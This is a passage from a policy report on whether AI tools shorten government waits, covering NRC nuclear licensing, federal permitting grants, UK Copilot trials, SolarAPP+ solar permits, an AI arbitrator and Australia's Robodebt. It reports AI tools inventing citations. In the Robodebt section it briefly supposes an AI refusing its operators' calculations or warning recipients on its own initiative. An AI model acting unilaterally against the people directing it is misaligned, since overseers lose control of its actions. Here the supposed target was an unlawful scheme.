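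The assignments also came with more help than real legal work usually does. In a reply published by Leiter Reports (2026), the Minnesota researchers acknowledge that a law firm partner doesn't usually hand over the source materials or explain how to use AI. The students didn't have to work out which sources mattered, which can be a large part of the job.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

The trial by Worledge and colleagues is the closest to an actual government decision. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest. The court must first check that the creditor's papers meet legal requirements, for example that the debt is not too old. The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff for review.

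The AI tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, read each file, gave a recommendation on whether it met each of seven requirements, and linked to the passages it relied on. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 real cases. Students with the tool saved an average of 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation but caught most of the tool's mistakes.

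The court's own staff spend about four minutes on each case, so 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. If the tool saved the staff the same 26%, the court would save about 500 hours a year. The creditor's wait would shorten by about one minute, unless the case had been waiting for a reviewer to become free.

Better checking could make some cases take longer. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 32% contained errors the creditor should have corrected first. Another 4% had defects so serious that the court should have refused judgment. A tool that catches these errors sends more papers back to the creditor, which adds days to the case but protects people from judgments they shouldn't have faced. This is clearly better for defendants, even though it would be considered a failure if success were measured by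 average elapsed time.

### Civil servants with an office assistant

The British government has run several trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The largest, the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), gave licences to 20,000 staff. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the experiment had no formal comparison group.

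The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without the tool. After adjusting for differences such as job type and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, about 4% of a working day. Users also rated their work as better. The department did not assign licences at random, and both the time and quality figures are self-reported.

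The trial covered only central office staff. Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, had no access to Copilot, so the result gives no direct evidence about how long people wait for help. Many users also said they spent the saved time on other work, such as planning and project delivery, which may be valuable but doesn't get claims processed sooner.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a Department for Business and Trade trial with 1,000 licences, in which staff kept diaries of what they used the tool for. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because Copilot made it possible, the department counted the time as lost. Copilot saved a little time on written tasks, but scheduling and making images took longer. Slides took seven minutes less, but according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*,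 they were worse and needed correcting. The department found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. Only 32% of participants returned a diary, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

### From hours saved to days saved

How much these savings shorten the wait depends on what an office does with the freed hours. Suppose an application needs 40 hours of official work and spends 100 days with the agency. A tool that cuts the work by 30% saves 12 hours, or about a day and a half. If the officials spend those hours on other projects, the applicant waits 98.5 days instead of 100.

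If they spend the hours on the backlog, the wait can shrink far more. In the earlier queue example, cutting the work on each case by a third cut elapsed time by 83%. Timing individual tasks in a trial can't show which of these happened, because the result would be the same 30% either way.

Trials of individual tasks also can't measure what happens between them. An applicant may take three weeks to answer a question that software wrote in a minute. A mistake in a fast draft may lead to a legal challenge months later, long after the trial has ended.

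A better trial would give the tool to randomly chosen permit offices and compare the number of days from application to decision with that in the other offices. Choosing cases at random within one office would work less well, because the time saved on the assisted cases would shorten the queue for the others too. The trial would also need to run long enough to include appeals, which for an environmental impact statement could mean several years.

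## Agencies that already use AI in permitting and licensing

Agencies that use AI on real applications record when each one arrives and when the decision goes out, so they could measure the total wait, which the trials missed. So far, American permitting agencies have mostly published forecasts of staff hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does publish review times, and they have fallen. But the NRC started using AI at about the same time that a new law, shorter deadlines and a reorganisation took effect, and its best-known fast review was well ahead of schedule before its own AI tool existed.

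### What the tools do

Before a formal review begins, staff check that the application is complete. The NRC typically allows 30 or 60 days for this. *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update* (Kock and Bowman, 2025), by two of the agency's directors, describes a pilot that uses AI to help with the check for nuclear fuel plants. Software can easily detect a missing chapter, but an inadequate one is harder to detect. TerraPower's application to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, took 24 months from filing to permit, including two months from filing to acceptance. An instant check would have saved at most 8% of the total time.

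Agencies also have to decide what level of environmental review a project needs. In January 2026 CEQ launched a pilot, CE Works, to help them determine whether a project qualifies for a categorical exclusion, according to Construction Owners' *White House Pilots Digital NEPA Permitting Tool* (2026). In *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, Zapatka (2026) found that 91% of energy-related federal actions went through as categorical exclusions. A tool like this can therefore help with many cases, but few of them would have taken years without it.

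Reviewers then look for earlier decisions on similar projects. Zapatka's figures come from NEPATEC 2.0, a collection of 120,000 NEPA documents that PNNL put into a standard format as part of its work on PermitAI, and the largest public collection of its kind. With a search tool, a reviewer can find how another agency dealt with the same problem without knowing which agency to ask. But the collection has few documents from some agencies that matter for energy projects, so a reviewer may find no precedent only because nobody supplied the document. The Department of Energy still called PermitAI an "emerging" platform in May 2026 on its page *Learn more about Streamlining Permitting and Identifying Undue Burdens on American Energy*.

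Comment-sorting tools group public comments by subject so that each specialist sees the relevant ones. The Interior Department received money in an earlier round of federal grants to improve one of these tools, Executive Gov reported. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses AI for the same job while it rewrites its regulations. It normally handles three to six new rules a year but had 33 in progress by May 2026, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

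The NRC was already using AI to sort public comments on its new rules when its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some of the final rules would miss their deadline. He gave processing the comments as one reason, along with a further review by the White House. The president had ordered the NRC to finish by November 2026, but in September Nieh told Reuters that the rewriting would continue "well into next year" (Murphy (2026), *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The software doesn't answer the comments, though the delay might have been worse without it.

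### The permitting council's tools

The Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council, usually called the Permitting Council, coordinates federal reviews of large infrastructure projects. In June 2026 it gave three agencies just over $14 million for new permitting software.

The largest share, $7.1 million, went to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands. Its permitting staff use five separate old computer systems. A new system will connect them, move each case to its next step and automate routine data entry. The Coast Guard, which approves bridges over navigable water, received $4.8 million for an online application system. The system automatically files documents and adds the agency's maps at the start of each case, tasks that staff have been doing by hand for every bridge.

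The remaining $2.8 million is for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which funds broadband networks. Its tool will draft the parts of an environmental assessment that are the same every time.

These tools are designed to avoid open-ended reasoning. In Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026), the council's director, Emily Domenech, says that some of the automated work is "not that complicated" and that the government could have adopted digital forms a decade ago. She also doesn't expect more lawsuits claiming that a machine made the decision, because officials still review every case and the software takes over tasks such as copying figures between spreadsheets. A planned feature of the Coast Guard's system goes further by scanning existing environmental and navigation documents to help compare ways of reducing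 a bridge's effects, which could save applicants hundreds of hours.

The cautious design makes the tools easier to defend in court but limits how much time they can save, because the expert's review, the consultation with other agencies and the public comment period all remain.

The Corps expects to save 42,000 staff hours a year, the work of 21 full-time employees. This would shorten its queue only if staff spent those hours on the backlog. For NTIA, the Permitting Council (2026) gives two different forecasts in consecutive sentences, a saving of 30 to 60 days per assessment and a saving of three to six weeks, or about 15% to 20%. Taken literally, the second forecast means that an assessment now takes 20 to 30 weeks and would still take 17 to 24.

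Nobody has yet measured either saving, and Domenech reports a larger one from a change that needed no AI. The council now treats a data centre, its power plant and its transmission line as one project and runs their reviews in parallel. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*, Domenech says this saved 25% of the time per project. That figure also comes without a method, but running reviews in parallel directly shortens the critical path.

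Later announcements also emphasise labour. In August the Permitting Council (2026) put $5.85 million into combining two agencies' endangered-species data in one planning tool. It forecast that the tool would save 114,400 staff hours and shorten consultations, but didn't say by how many days. In October it announced another $32 million, which it said could let projects break ground "months sooner". The same month, a separate federal technology fund awarded $83 million for projects that include AI agents and faster environmental reviews (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). Funding is growing quickly, so actual before-and-after figures may appear within a year or two.

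### The Kemmerer reactor review

The NRC has made the strongest claim of any of these agencies about elapsed time. On 25 June 2026 its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening the agency's reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports a saving of months. Sall also said that the agency was still testing how far automated tools could improve its work.

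The NRC's main tool is a chatbot called SimplifAI, which runs on an OpenAI model and uses the agency's own documents to answer questions. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to look up precedents and compare documents. Three months before the claim about saving months, Sall said that most of the agency's AI uses were "still at a pilot stage", according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

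People most often cite the Kemmerer review as proof that the NRC has become faster. TerraPower wanted to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, a type the NRC had little recent experience with. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* page, the safety review took 18 months, nine fewer than planned.

| Date | What happened | Target for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | NRC accepts the application | August 2026 |
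| February 2025 | NRC reports that its draft safety evaluation is done, a month early | June 2026 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14300 tells the NRC to limit new-reactor reviews to 18 months | June 2026 |
| 2 July 2025 | NRC shortens the schedule again | End of December 2025 |
| August 2025 | NRC launches SimplifAI | End of December 2025 |
| 1 December 2025 | NRC announces the final safety evaluation | (finished) |
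| 4 March 2026 | NRC announces the construction permit | (granted) |

Eight of the nine months were therefore already in the schedule before SimplifAI existed. *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (Nuclear News, 2025) shows that the first two also came before the executive order. The tool can account for part of the last month, and perhaps it helped staff keep a promise they had already made. Some of them may have used Copilot earlier, but general office software seems unlikely to account for much of the rest.

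When the NRC shortened the schedule in July, it credited "frequent and productive engagements with TerraPower, along with other efficiency gains" (NRC, 2025). When the safety review ended, it thanked the company for answering questions promptly (NRC, 2025). Neither announcement mentions AI.

The nine months also overstate what TerraPower gained. The commissioners still had to vote on the safety evaluation, and the permit came three months after it. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) reports that the permit arrived five months ahead of the original August target. On that basis, the wait after acceptance fell from 27 months to 22, about a fifth. The plant is due in 2030, three years later than the Department of Energy first intended.

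Even so, 18 months is far less than the 42-month baseline Dave and colleagues used in their licensing model. Construction permits and design certifications are different approvals, but the comparison suggests their baseline was already out of date when they proposed using AI agents to shorten it.

### Faster reviews before the chatbot

The NRC had been finishing reviews early for some time. It completed the safety review of the Hermes test reactor in 18 months instead of 21, and the review of its successor, Hermes 2, in 10 months instead of 14. Hermes 2 went quickly partly because the NRC reused environmental work from the first reactor. Both projects had their permits by the end of 2024.

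An agency can also finish ahead of plan because the plan was too generous. Kock and Bowman say this was true of the NRC's routine work, where past data showed that estimates still included a margin. Until the 2024 financial year, the agency had a one-year target for most requests from operating reactors. It then began estimating a completion date for each case. After a year, average review time had fallen by 18% and staff hours by 6%, presumably because easy cases were no longer given a full year.

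Kock and Bowman also break down the changes between 2023 and 2025 by type of request. Their figures cover both elapsed time and touch time, which is rare.

| Request from an operating reactor | Fall in review time | Fall in staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Licence changes under a simplified procedure | 9% | 11% |
| Licence changes that adopt standard industry wording | 18% | 52% |
| Other licence changes | 15% | 18% |
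| Exceptions to engineering codes | 8% | 11% |

For changes that adopt standard wording, staff did less than half the work they used to, but the company got its answer only 18% sooner. If an AI tool halved the staff hours on a similar request, there is no reason to expect the wait to shrink by more than 18% unless the agency also changed its deadlines or its queue.

### The law, the order and the reorganisation

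Two political decisions did more than any software to push the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change. One was the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. It told the agency to make licensing more efficient and to rewrite its mission statement to cover enabling nuclear power as well as keeping it safe. The act also gave the agency new powers to hire and pay staff, and led to a cut from $318 to $148 in the hourly fee for some work on advanced reactors.

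Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to limit reviews to 18 months for applications to build and run new reactors and 12 months for applications to keep running old ones. To enforce these deadlines, it also called for caps on the hourly fees the agency can recover from applicants. The NRC revised its standard schedules the same day, cutting them by about 47% on average. Managers now use these schedules to guide how they assign staff, but the 47% cut is in planned review times, not measured ones.

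The order also called for a reorganisation, which the NRC scheduled for June 2026, with a new office for advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to limit its independent safety committee to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. For some licence renewals, the agency now writes an environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement. This removes the public comment period on the draft, which saves time with or without AI.

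Industry gives most of the credit to these changes. In Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands*, Todd Abrajano, head of the US Nuclear Industry Council, a trade group, says that Congress provided the driving force and that a change of culture at the top matters most. Trade groups have an interest in praising the politicians who helped them, but the Kemmerer dates fit his account better than one based on AI.

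### How much credit AI deserves

AI probably saved no more than about a month on the Kemmerer review, and possibly nothing. Sall could well be right that it saves months on reviews that started later. A reviewer who finds the relevant precedent in a minute might not need to send the company a formal question, and Dave and colleagues estimate that each cycle of question and answer takes 60 to 90 days. Avoiding one or two of these cycles on the critical path would save months.

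Proving that AI speeds up NRC reviews is difficult. The NRC's *Efficiency in Action*, a March 2026 presentation, lists AI as one of seven efficiency strategies, alongside better scheduling and more contact with applicants before they file. The NRC planned 18 months for its review of a reactor at Long Mott in Texas and 17 for one at Clinch River in Tennessee, and staff had the chatbot for more of those reviews than for Kemmerer's. But both schedules follow the new limits, so finishing on time would not show how much AI contributed. At Clinch River, an early environmental assessment came out nearly three months ahead of schedule, and Kock and Bowman think good relationships with Tribal governments from previous reviews probably helped.

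AI's contribution could also be larger than the review times suggest, because they don't show any delay it prevents by letting a smaller staff keep the same pace. The NRC lost a net total of about 500 staff from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly to voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Over roughly the same period, the NRC used only one of its three new powers, paying bonuses to 18 people. It also expects many more applications for advanced reactors. In an interview with MeriTalk, Sall describes AI as one way to meet that demand "without sacrificing rigor".

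The NRC planned to extend AI to more of its licensing work in 2026 and to pilot AI agents. It could measure how much time the tools save by giving them to some review teams a few months before others, keeping the deadlines the same, and comparing when the teams finish their reviews.

### Medicines and planning records

Two well-known examples from outside nuclear power give impressive before-and-after figures, but both are for staff time.

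The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In May 2025 it announced that it had completed its first pilot of AI-assisted scientific review, and quoted an official as saying that some review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a standard new-drug application is about ten months, so saving three days once would shorten the review by about 1%. The effect would be larger if the same reviewer had many such tasks in a row, but the announcement included no data on approval times.

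The British government made a similar claim in June 2025 for Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents and paper maps into digital data. In council trials it took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. Extract helps planning officers find out, for example, that a house stands in a conservation area, but it doesn't decide applications. Councils in England normally have eight weeks to decide a small planning application and 13 weeks for a large one. If an old map would have taken two hours to process by hand, the applicant saves about two hours, plus any time saved because the officer has a shorter queue.

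### Invented studies in official work

AI tools also make mistakes that can use up the time they save. In July 2025 CNN reported that Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, had invented studies, according to people at the agency. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and the agency's commissioner said that staff did not have to use it.

Two months earlier, the news outlet NOTUS had found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited studies that didn't exist. The Washington Post then found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the references. The health department described the problem as "minor citation and formatting errors" and corrected the document. That description understates the problem, because a study that doesn't exist can't support the claim it is cited for.

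Neither document was a permit, and the same mistake in a permit could cause a much longer delay if a court then set the decision aside. An agency can prevent this by having someone open every source, which is slow, or by using software to check that each source exists, which is quick but doesn't show that the source supports the claim. The specialists who marked the DraftNEPABench drafts also found faulty citations, so the problem can affect environmental reviews too.

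Domenech says that copying and pasting by hand puts mistakes into the Coast Guard's bridge permits, and the new system should remove many of them. Another advantage of the Permitting Council's narrow approach is that a system that moves an applicant's data from one form to another is much less likely to introduce false information than one that writes an analysis.

### Whether faster nuclear review is less safe

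An overlooked mistake could do the most harm in nuclear licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety and explain why it is safe. They say that generating the documents with a language model skips the thinking the documents are supposed to record, and that even a tiny error could have catastrophic effects. They also worry that giving models access to sensitive nuclear data could help weapons spread. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a complete ban.

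Their argument is persuasive for software that writes the safety case, such as the tool behind the Energy Department's one-day licensing chapter, which had trouble with safety limits. The department answered in Nuclear News that the same tool finds gaps and contradictions that might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. Both can be true, and an applicant could use AI to look for errors without letting it write the analysis. The argument is much weaker against a chatbot that helps an NRC expert find an old decision, provided the expert reads the decision.

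A ban would also leave most of the acceleration in place, because most of it comes from deadlines, a narrower scope and changed rules. Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the NRC, addressed these measures in a September 2026 letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They support more efficient regulation but doubt that the agency has assessed how its changes to 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents will together affect safety. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. Kaptur and Murray asked what results would make the NRC restore a rule it had removed.

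Nieh told a House subcommittee in April that the new approach was "not a shortcut", and told reporters that much of the technical work behind the rules had been under way for more than a decade. Those statements reasonably address preparation, but not the combined effects of the changes. Each change could be sound by itself and still remove a check that another depends on.

The Kemmerer reactor has no safety record yet to show whether NRC staff missed anything in their review. It has only a construction permit, and TerraPower's subsidiary will need a separate operating licence to run it. Staff will have another chance to catch problems when they review the application for that licence, but the executive order's 18-month limit applies to that review too.

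## Approvals and rulings issued by software without an official

In some American cities, a contractor can get a rooftop solar permit without an official reading the application. Software checks the design, and the median wait is zero days. This is the best evidence that automation can eliminate a bureaucratic delay, because waiting times have been measured, which is not yet true of the Permitting Council's tools. But the whole project, from application to passed inspection, got only about a third shorter.

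Decisions suited to automation share several features. The criteria are set in advance, so two careful reviewers would almost always agree. The applicant supplies the facts as numbers and menu choices, which software can compare directly with the criteria. A mistake in one case does limited harm, and a person checks the result afterwards, while it can still be corrected. Australia's automated decisions about welfare debts lacked most of these features, and the government will be paying compensation until at least 2028.

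### Instant permits for rooftop solar

Most rooftop solar systems in the United States need a permit from the city or county. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal laboratory now called NLR, launched SolarAPP+ in July 2021 to issue these permits automatically. The contractor enters the specifications of the panels and any battery, and the software checks them against national model codes for building and wiring. If the design complies, the software approves it at once. The contractor pays the fee and receives the permit, either from SolarAPP+ or from the city's online system. Designs outside the eligibility rules go to city staff as before.

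The software also produces a wiring diagram and a checklist for the inspector, who visits after installation to confirm that the rooftop system matches the approved design. None of this requires a language model. *Final Technical Report* (Dalecki, Cook and colleagues, 2025) still listed AI in permitting as a possible subject for future research.

*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) compared SolarAPP+ permits with ordinary ones in cities and counties that used both. The table gives the median for each in business days.

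| Stage | Ordinary permit | SolarAPP+ | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit review, solar only | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Application to passed inspection, solar only | 47.5 | 33 | 14.5 |
| Permit review, solar with battery | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Application to passed inspection, solar with battery | 52 | 29 | 23 |

An ordinary review takes 25 to 60 minutes of staff time. Even an hour is less than 2% of a wait of seven working days, so for nearly all of that time, staff weren't working on the application. SolarAPP+ eliminated both the staff review and the queue for it. About 13% of ordinary permits took more than 30 business days, compared with fewer than 1% of SolarAPP+ permits.

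The time saved on the whole project is suspiciously large, though. Making a seven-day step instant should by itself save about seven days, yet solar-only projects finished 14.5 days sooner. Part of the gap may come from how Cook and colleagues measured the review, since their seven days exclude time that contractors spent revising a design. Contractors may also book a crew earlier when they know the permit will be instant. But the comparison did not control for differences between contractors, and the ones who chose SolarAPP+ may have been faster anyway. Seven days is therefore the safer estimate of the time the software saved.

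The newest evaluation, NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), covers 37,393 permits, about twice as many as the year before, and reports a saving of 12 business days. The saving shrank even though projects with batteries, which had saved the most time, rose from about a quarter of the total to nearly three-quarters. It may have shrunk because the earliest users were unusually efficient contractors, or because ordinary reviews became faster.

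### What still takes time after an instant permit

The remaining 33 business days, about six and a half weeks, go mostly to installing the system and getting it through inspection. An AI running at 50 times human speed would do more than six years' worth of human thinking in that time.

About 35% of solar-only projects with a SolarAPP+ permit failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of those without one. Excluding Phoenix, the SolarAPP+ projects failed slightly less often, at 23% against 26%, so skipping the human review does not seem to have let through many bad designs. Poor workmanship contributed to 78% of the SolarAPP+ failures with a known cause. Another 13% involved rescheduling, mainly because the homeowner or contractor wasn't available when the inspector came.

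*California advances bill enabling remote inspections of residential solar and storage systems* (Casey, 2026) describes a bill that could spare homeowners the wait for an inspector's visit, though someone would still have to fix a badly installed panel.

The electricity company must also approve the system, once before construction and again before the homeowner can switch it on. In the typical sequence, set out in NLR's *Solar Permitting, Inspection, and Interconnection Timelines*, the company reviews the design while the city reviews the permit application. *Data Analytics for Residential PV from Permit to Interconnect* (Cook, Ardani and colleagues, 2023) found that the first approval took between 0 and 24 business days and the final one between 0 and 72. If the company takes 24 days to approve the design, an instant city permit may save the homeowner no time, because construction still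 has to wait for the company. The 33 days don't include the final approval, which comes after the inspection.

Local governments were also slow to adopt the software. The 97 that had done so by the end of 2023 took a median of 505 business days, nearly two years, to get from first contact to a pilot. Common obstacles were connecting SolarAPP+ to existing permit software, processing payments and reconciling it with local codes. The software had been available for two years when more than 70 of the 97 adopted it in the last months of 2023, largely because a California law had begun to require automatic permitting.

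### The AI arbitrator

A dispute is harder to automate than a permit because the two sides disagree about the facts and one of them usually loses. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to accept a neutral person's ruling. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs many US arbitrations, introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes. It handles two-party cases without live witnesses, and The National Law Review reports a limit of $25,000 per claim.

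In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator process, both sides submit their claims and evidence in writing, then confirm that the AI has summarised them correctly, a step meant to catch misunderstandings early. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, which the parties never see, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that a person makes every final decision, so the tool does not issue rulings by itself, despite its name.

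The AAA says that cases finished 20% to 25% faster in early testing. It also projects that a case which usually takes 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45, according to Akin's *International Arbitration*. That would be a cut of 40% to 50%, but at the speed seen in early testing, the same case would take about 45 to 60 days.

Real cases can't yet show which figure is right. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A company that wants to delay paying a debt has little reason to agree.

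Even 30 days is far longer than the software needs to write a draft. Most of that time presumably goes to the parties preparing their documents and answering each other, and to the arbitrator reading everything. Removing the arbitrator would save some time, but the winner might then be unable to enforce the award. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz says it is questionable whether a purely AI-made award is enforceable under federal law.

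### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated a decision about benefits and had no equivalent of the solar inspector. Under the scheme, the government told welfare recipients that it had overpaid them and demanded the money back. It affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the poorest in the country, according to The Independent.

The software took a person's income from tax records, averaged it across the fortnights of the period, and used the result to calculate the benefit they should have received. If the actual payments had been higher, the difference became a debt. But benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so the calculation was wrong for anyone with irregular work, as the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* explains.

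Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half. The software would average the income over the whole year, treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits instead of nothing, and calculate a debt that did not exist.

This was also the legal defect, because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight and so could not prove that the person owed anything. The scheme ended in 2019 after a court ruled it illegal. Putting it right has taken much longer than the scheme lasted. In the table below, the dates up to 2025 come from The Conversation and the later ones from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

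| Date | Step in the repair |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Victims file the first class action |
| November 2020 | The government agrees to repay A$751 million in debts, plus A$112 million in interest |
| July 2023 | A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, publishes its final report |
| September 2024 | Lawyers for the victims appeal the first settlement |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay another A$475 million |
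| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves the new settlement |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected period for fixed payments |
| Mid-2028 | Expected start of individually assessed payments |

The victims' lawyers reopened the first settlement after the royal commission obtained important evidence they had lacked when they made it, according to Services Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, or more than A$5,000 for each person affected. Administering the new settlement may cost up to A$60 million. The royal commission also heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides.

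The individual assessments will begin about 13 years after Robodebt did. They are slow because someone has to look at each person's circumstances, a step Robodebt had saved time by skipping.

### Whether modern AI would have done better

Robodebt applied one bad formula hundreds of thousands of times. A defender of automation could fairly object that a modern AI system is very different. A language model can read payslips, interpret a letter about a lost job and flag that averaging income makes no sense for a seasonal worker.

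This would have prevented many of the false debts, but only if the payslips were in the file. Even a highly intelligent system cannot work out fortnightly amounts from an annual total alone. Without the payslips, a better system would have had to ask the person or the employer and wait for a reply, and Robodebt got much of its speed by skipping that step.

The scheme's managers also had good advice about the formula. According to the BBC, the royal commission found evidence that senior public servants who designed and ran Robodebt knew it was unlawful. An AI that only flagged the problem to them would have added nothing new. It might have helped by refusing to calculate the debts or by warning the recipients, but the same managers would have decided whether to install an AI that could do that.

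Modern AI can also fail in ways that a formula can't. In August 2025 a Montreal arbitrator threw out a claim against a Quebec health authority because the claimant had missed deadlines. The arbitrator had used an AI tool, and every legal citation in the award was invented, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A court annulled the award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had delegated the decision to the tool, though arbitrators may still use AI for assistance.

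The losing side went to court in November, three months after the award (Daily Jus, *No Delegation of Judgment*, 2026). More than eight months after the award, the judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026). If the tool saved the arbitrator a week of writing, it did so at the expense of more than thirty weeks for the parties.

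A human arbitrator issued this award, so having a person formally in charge did not prevent the mistake. Looking up the citations would have prevented it, and newer tools can do that themselves, so this kind of failure should become rarer.

Language models' mistakes will probably remain less uniform than Robodebt's. Robodebt made the same mistake for everyone with irregular earnings, which multiplied the harm but also meant that one legal argument could cover all of them. A language model may misread one person's letter and understand the next person's, so each victim might have to discover and prove a separate mistake. An agency could reduce this risk by having people recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody has appealed.

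### Which decisions could become automatic

SolarAPP+ can issue approvals instantly because experts had already defined a safe installation in the model codes, and the software applies those standards to every application. Governments could do the same for other common decisions that require little judgment, such as renewing a licence when nothing has changed or confirming that a small project falls within a categorical exclusion defined by its size.

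AI could extend this to applications made up of drawings and letters. A language model could turn them into the numbers that a fixed rule needs, much as the British government's Extract tool does with old planning maps. The applicant could then confirm those numbers, as the parties do with the AAA's summaries, before the rule is applied. Anyone who later disputed the decision could see whether the facts or the rule had been wrong.

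The risk also depends on which answers the software may give without a person. Automatically approving a solar permit is fairly safe, because an inspector comes before anyone switches the system on. In the Los Angeles debt cases, automatically ruling for the creditor would be much riskier, since it would create a judgment against someone who never responded and may not know about the case. Software could safely return defective papers to the creditor while people decide whether to grant judgments. That could catch many of the errors the court now misses. Robodebt automated the riskier kind of answer by demanding money from people who were often in a poor position to fight it.

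Some decisions don't fit this approach. BLM can't approve a drilling permit until people have visited the site. A large environmental review has to weigh harms and benefits that no formula can convert into one another. A mistake in a reactor's safety case could cause a catastrophe before a later check found it. An agency also gains less from writing a detailed rule for a decision it makes twice a year than for one it makes 20,000 times.

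Legislators can let software make some decisions by replacing questions of judgment with measurable rules. If a planning law sets a maximum height instead of asking whether a building suits its street, software can check the drawings against the limit. Neighbours can then argue about the street when the council sets the limit, but they can no longer argue about each building. This works for ordinary houses, where a council can predict most of what people will want to build, but it works badly for a first-of-a-kind factory or power plant that nobody had in mind when writing the rules. A fast AI's most ambitious plans would probably depend on such projects.

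## Waiting periods, hearings and human sign-off required by law

Even when software could settle a matter at once, the law may require an agency to wait for public comments, hold a hearing or have an official decide. If AI did all the drafting and analysis for a major federal rule instantly, the rule would still take about four months to take effect, or ten if the White House used its full review period.

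### The minimum times

Many time limits in administrative law are deadlines, which a fast agency can beat. For example, the White House has up to 90 days to review an important rule, but it could finish in an afternoon. The table instead lists periods meant for people other than the official doing the work.

| Step | Time | Source of the requirement | What can run alongside it | In an emergency |
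|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a proposed rule | No fixed number; usually 30 to 60 days | Administrative Procedure Act; Executive Order 12866 recommends 60 | Comments on related paperwork | Agency can skip it for "good cause" |
| Delay before a rule takes effect | 30 days | Administrative Procedure Act | The 60-day delay below | Agency can skip it for good cause |
| Delay before a major rule takes effect | 60 days | Congressional Review Act | The 30-day delay above | Agency can skip it for good cause |
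| Clearance of a new government form | 90 days (60 + 30) | Paperwork Reduction Act | Comments on the rule that needs the form | White House can approve the form for up to 180 days |
| Comments on a draft environmental impact statement | 45 days until 2025; now varies by agency | CEQ regulations, then agency procedures | Reviews for other permits | Agency can use special arrangements |
| Large merger | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer | Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | Reviews in other countries | Government can end the wait early |
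| Consultation with a tribe on historic sites | Up to 30 days to answer each finding | National Historic Preservation Act regulations | Environmental review | 7 days |
| Time to sue | 60 days for NRC licensing decisions; six years for many others | Hobbs Act; general federal time limit | Construction, unless a court stops it | No general exception |

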